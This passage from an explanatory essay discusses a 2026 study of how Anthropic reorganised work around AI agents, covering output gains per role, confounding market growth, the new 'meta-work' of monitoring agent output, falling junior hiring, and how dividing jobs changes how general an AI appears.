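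Anthropic has gone further than most companies in reorganising its own work, and *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. By August 2026, the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports the study's figures for changes between December 2025 and May 2026. Commits per engineer rose to about 5.1 times their earlier level, contracts processed per legal employee to 3.1 times, deals closed per salesperson to 1.7 times, and hires per recruiter to 1.4 times.

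These figures support the case for reorganisation, since a signed contract or a new employee is closer to a finished result than a commit. They are weaker evidence of how much AI contributed, because demand for Anthropic's products was growing very quickly, which would make deals easier to close with or without agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose as the same employees adopted new AI tools. This rules out the possibility that better workers just used the tools more, but it doesn't rule out the effect of a growing market.

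The reorganisation also moved the bottleneck to keeping up with the agents' output. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read it all. They responded by building tools to follow the agents' work and by monitoring it in bulk, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". The agents created this work for humans, and O\*NET's fixed list of tasks does not include it. Hiring managers began to emphasise judgment and autonomy more, and the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Financial Express.

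Reorganising jobs can also change how general an AI appears, even if its abilities stay the same. Anthropic's January report suggests that AI could take over property managers' bookkeeping and leave them with negotiations. In a company with fifty property managers, an AI that can do the bookkeeping can do part of each job. If the company moved all the bookkeeping into a single new job, the AI might be able to do nearly all of that job and hardly any of what remained in the other fifty.

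Some jobs are hard to divide in this way. A person who negotiates a lease may need to know which tenants pay late, and may have learned this by doing the accounts. If someone now has to write this down and pass it on, that adds a step to the work. Teachers have a different problem, because AI can help them prepare lessons much faster without shortening their time in the classroom. A school could use the hours saved to teach smaller groups, but it would still need a teacher in every room.
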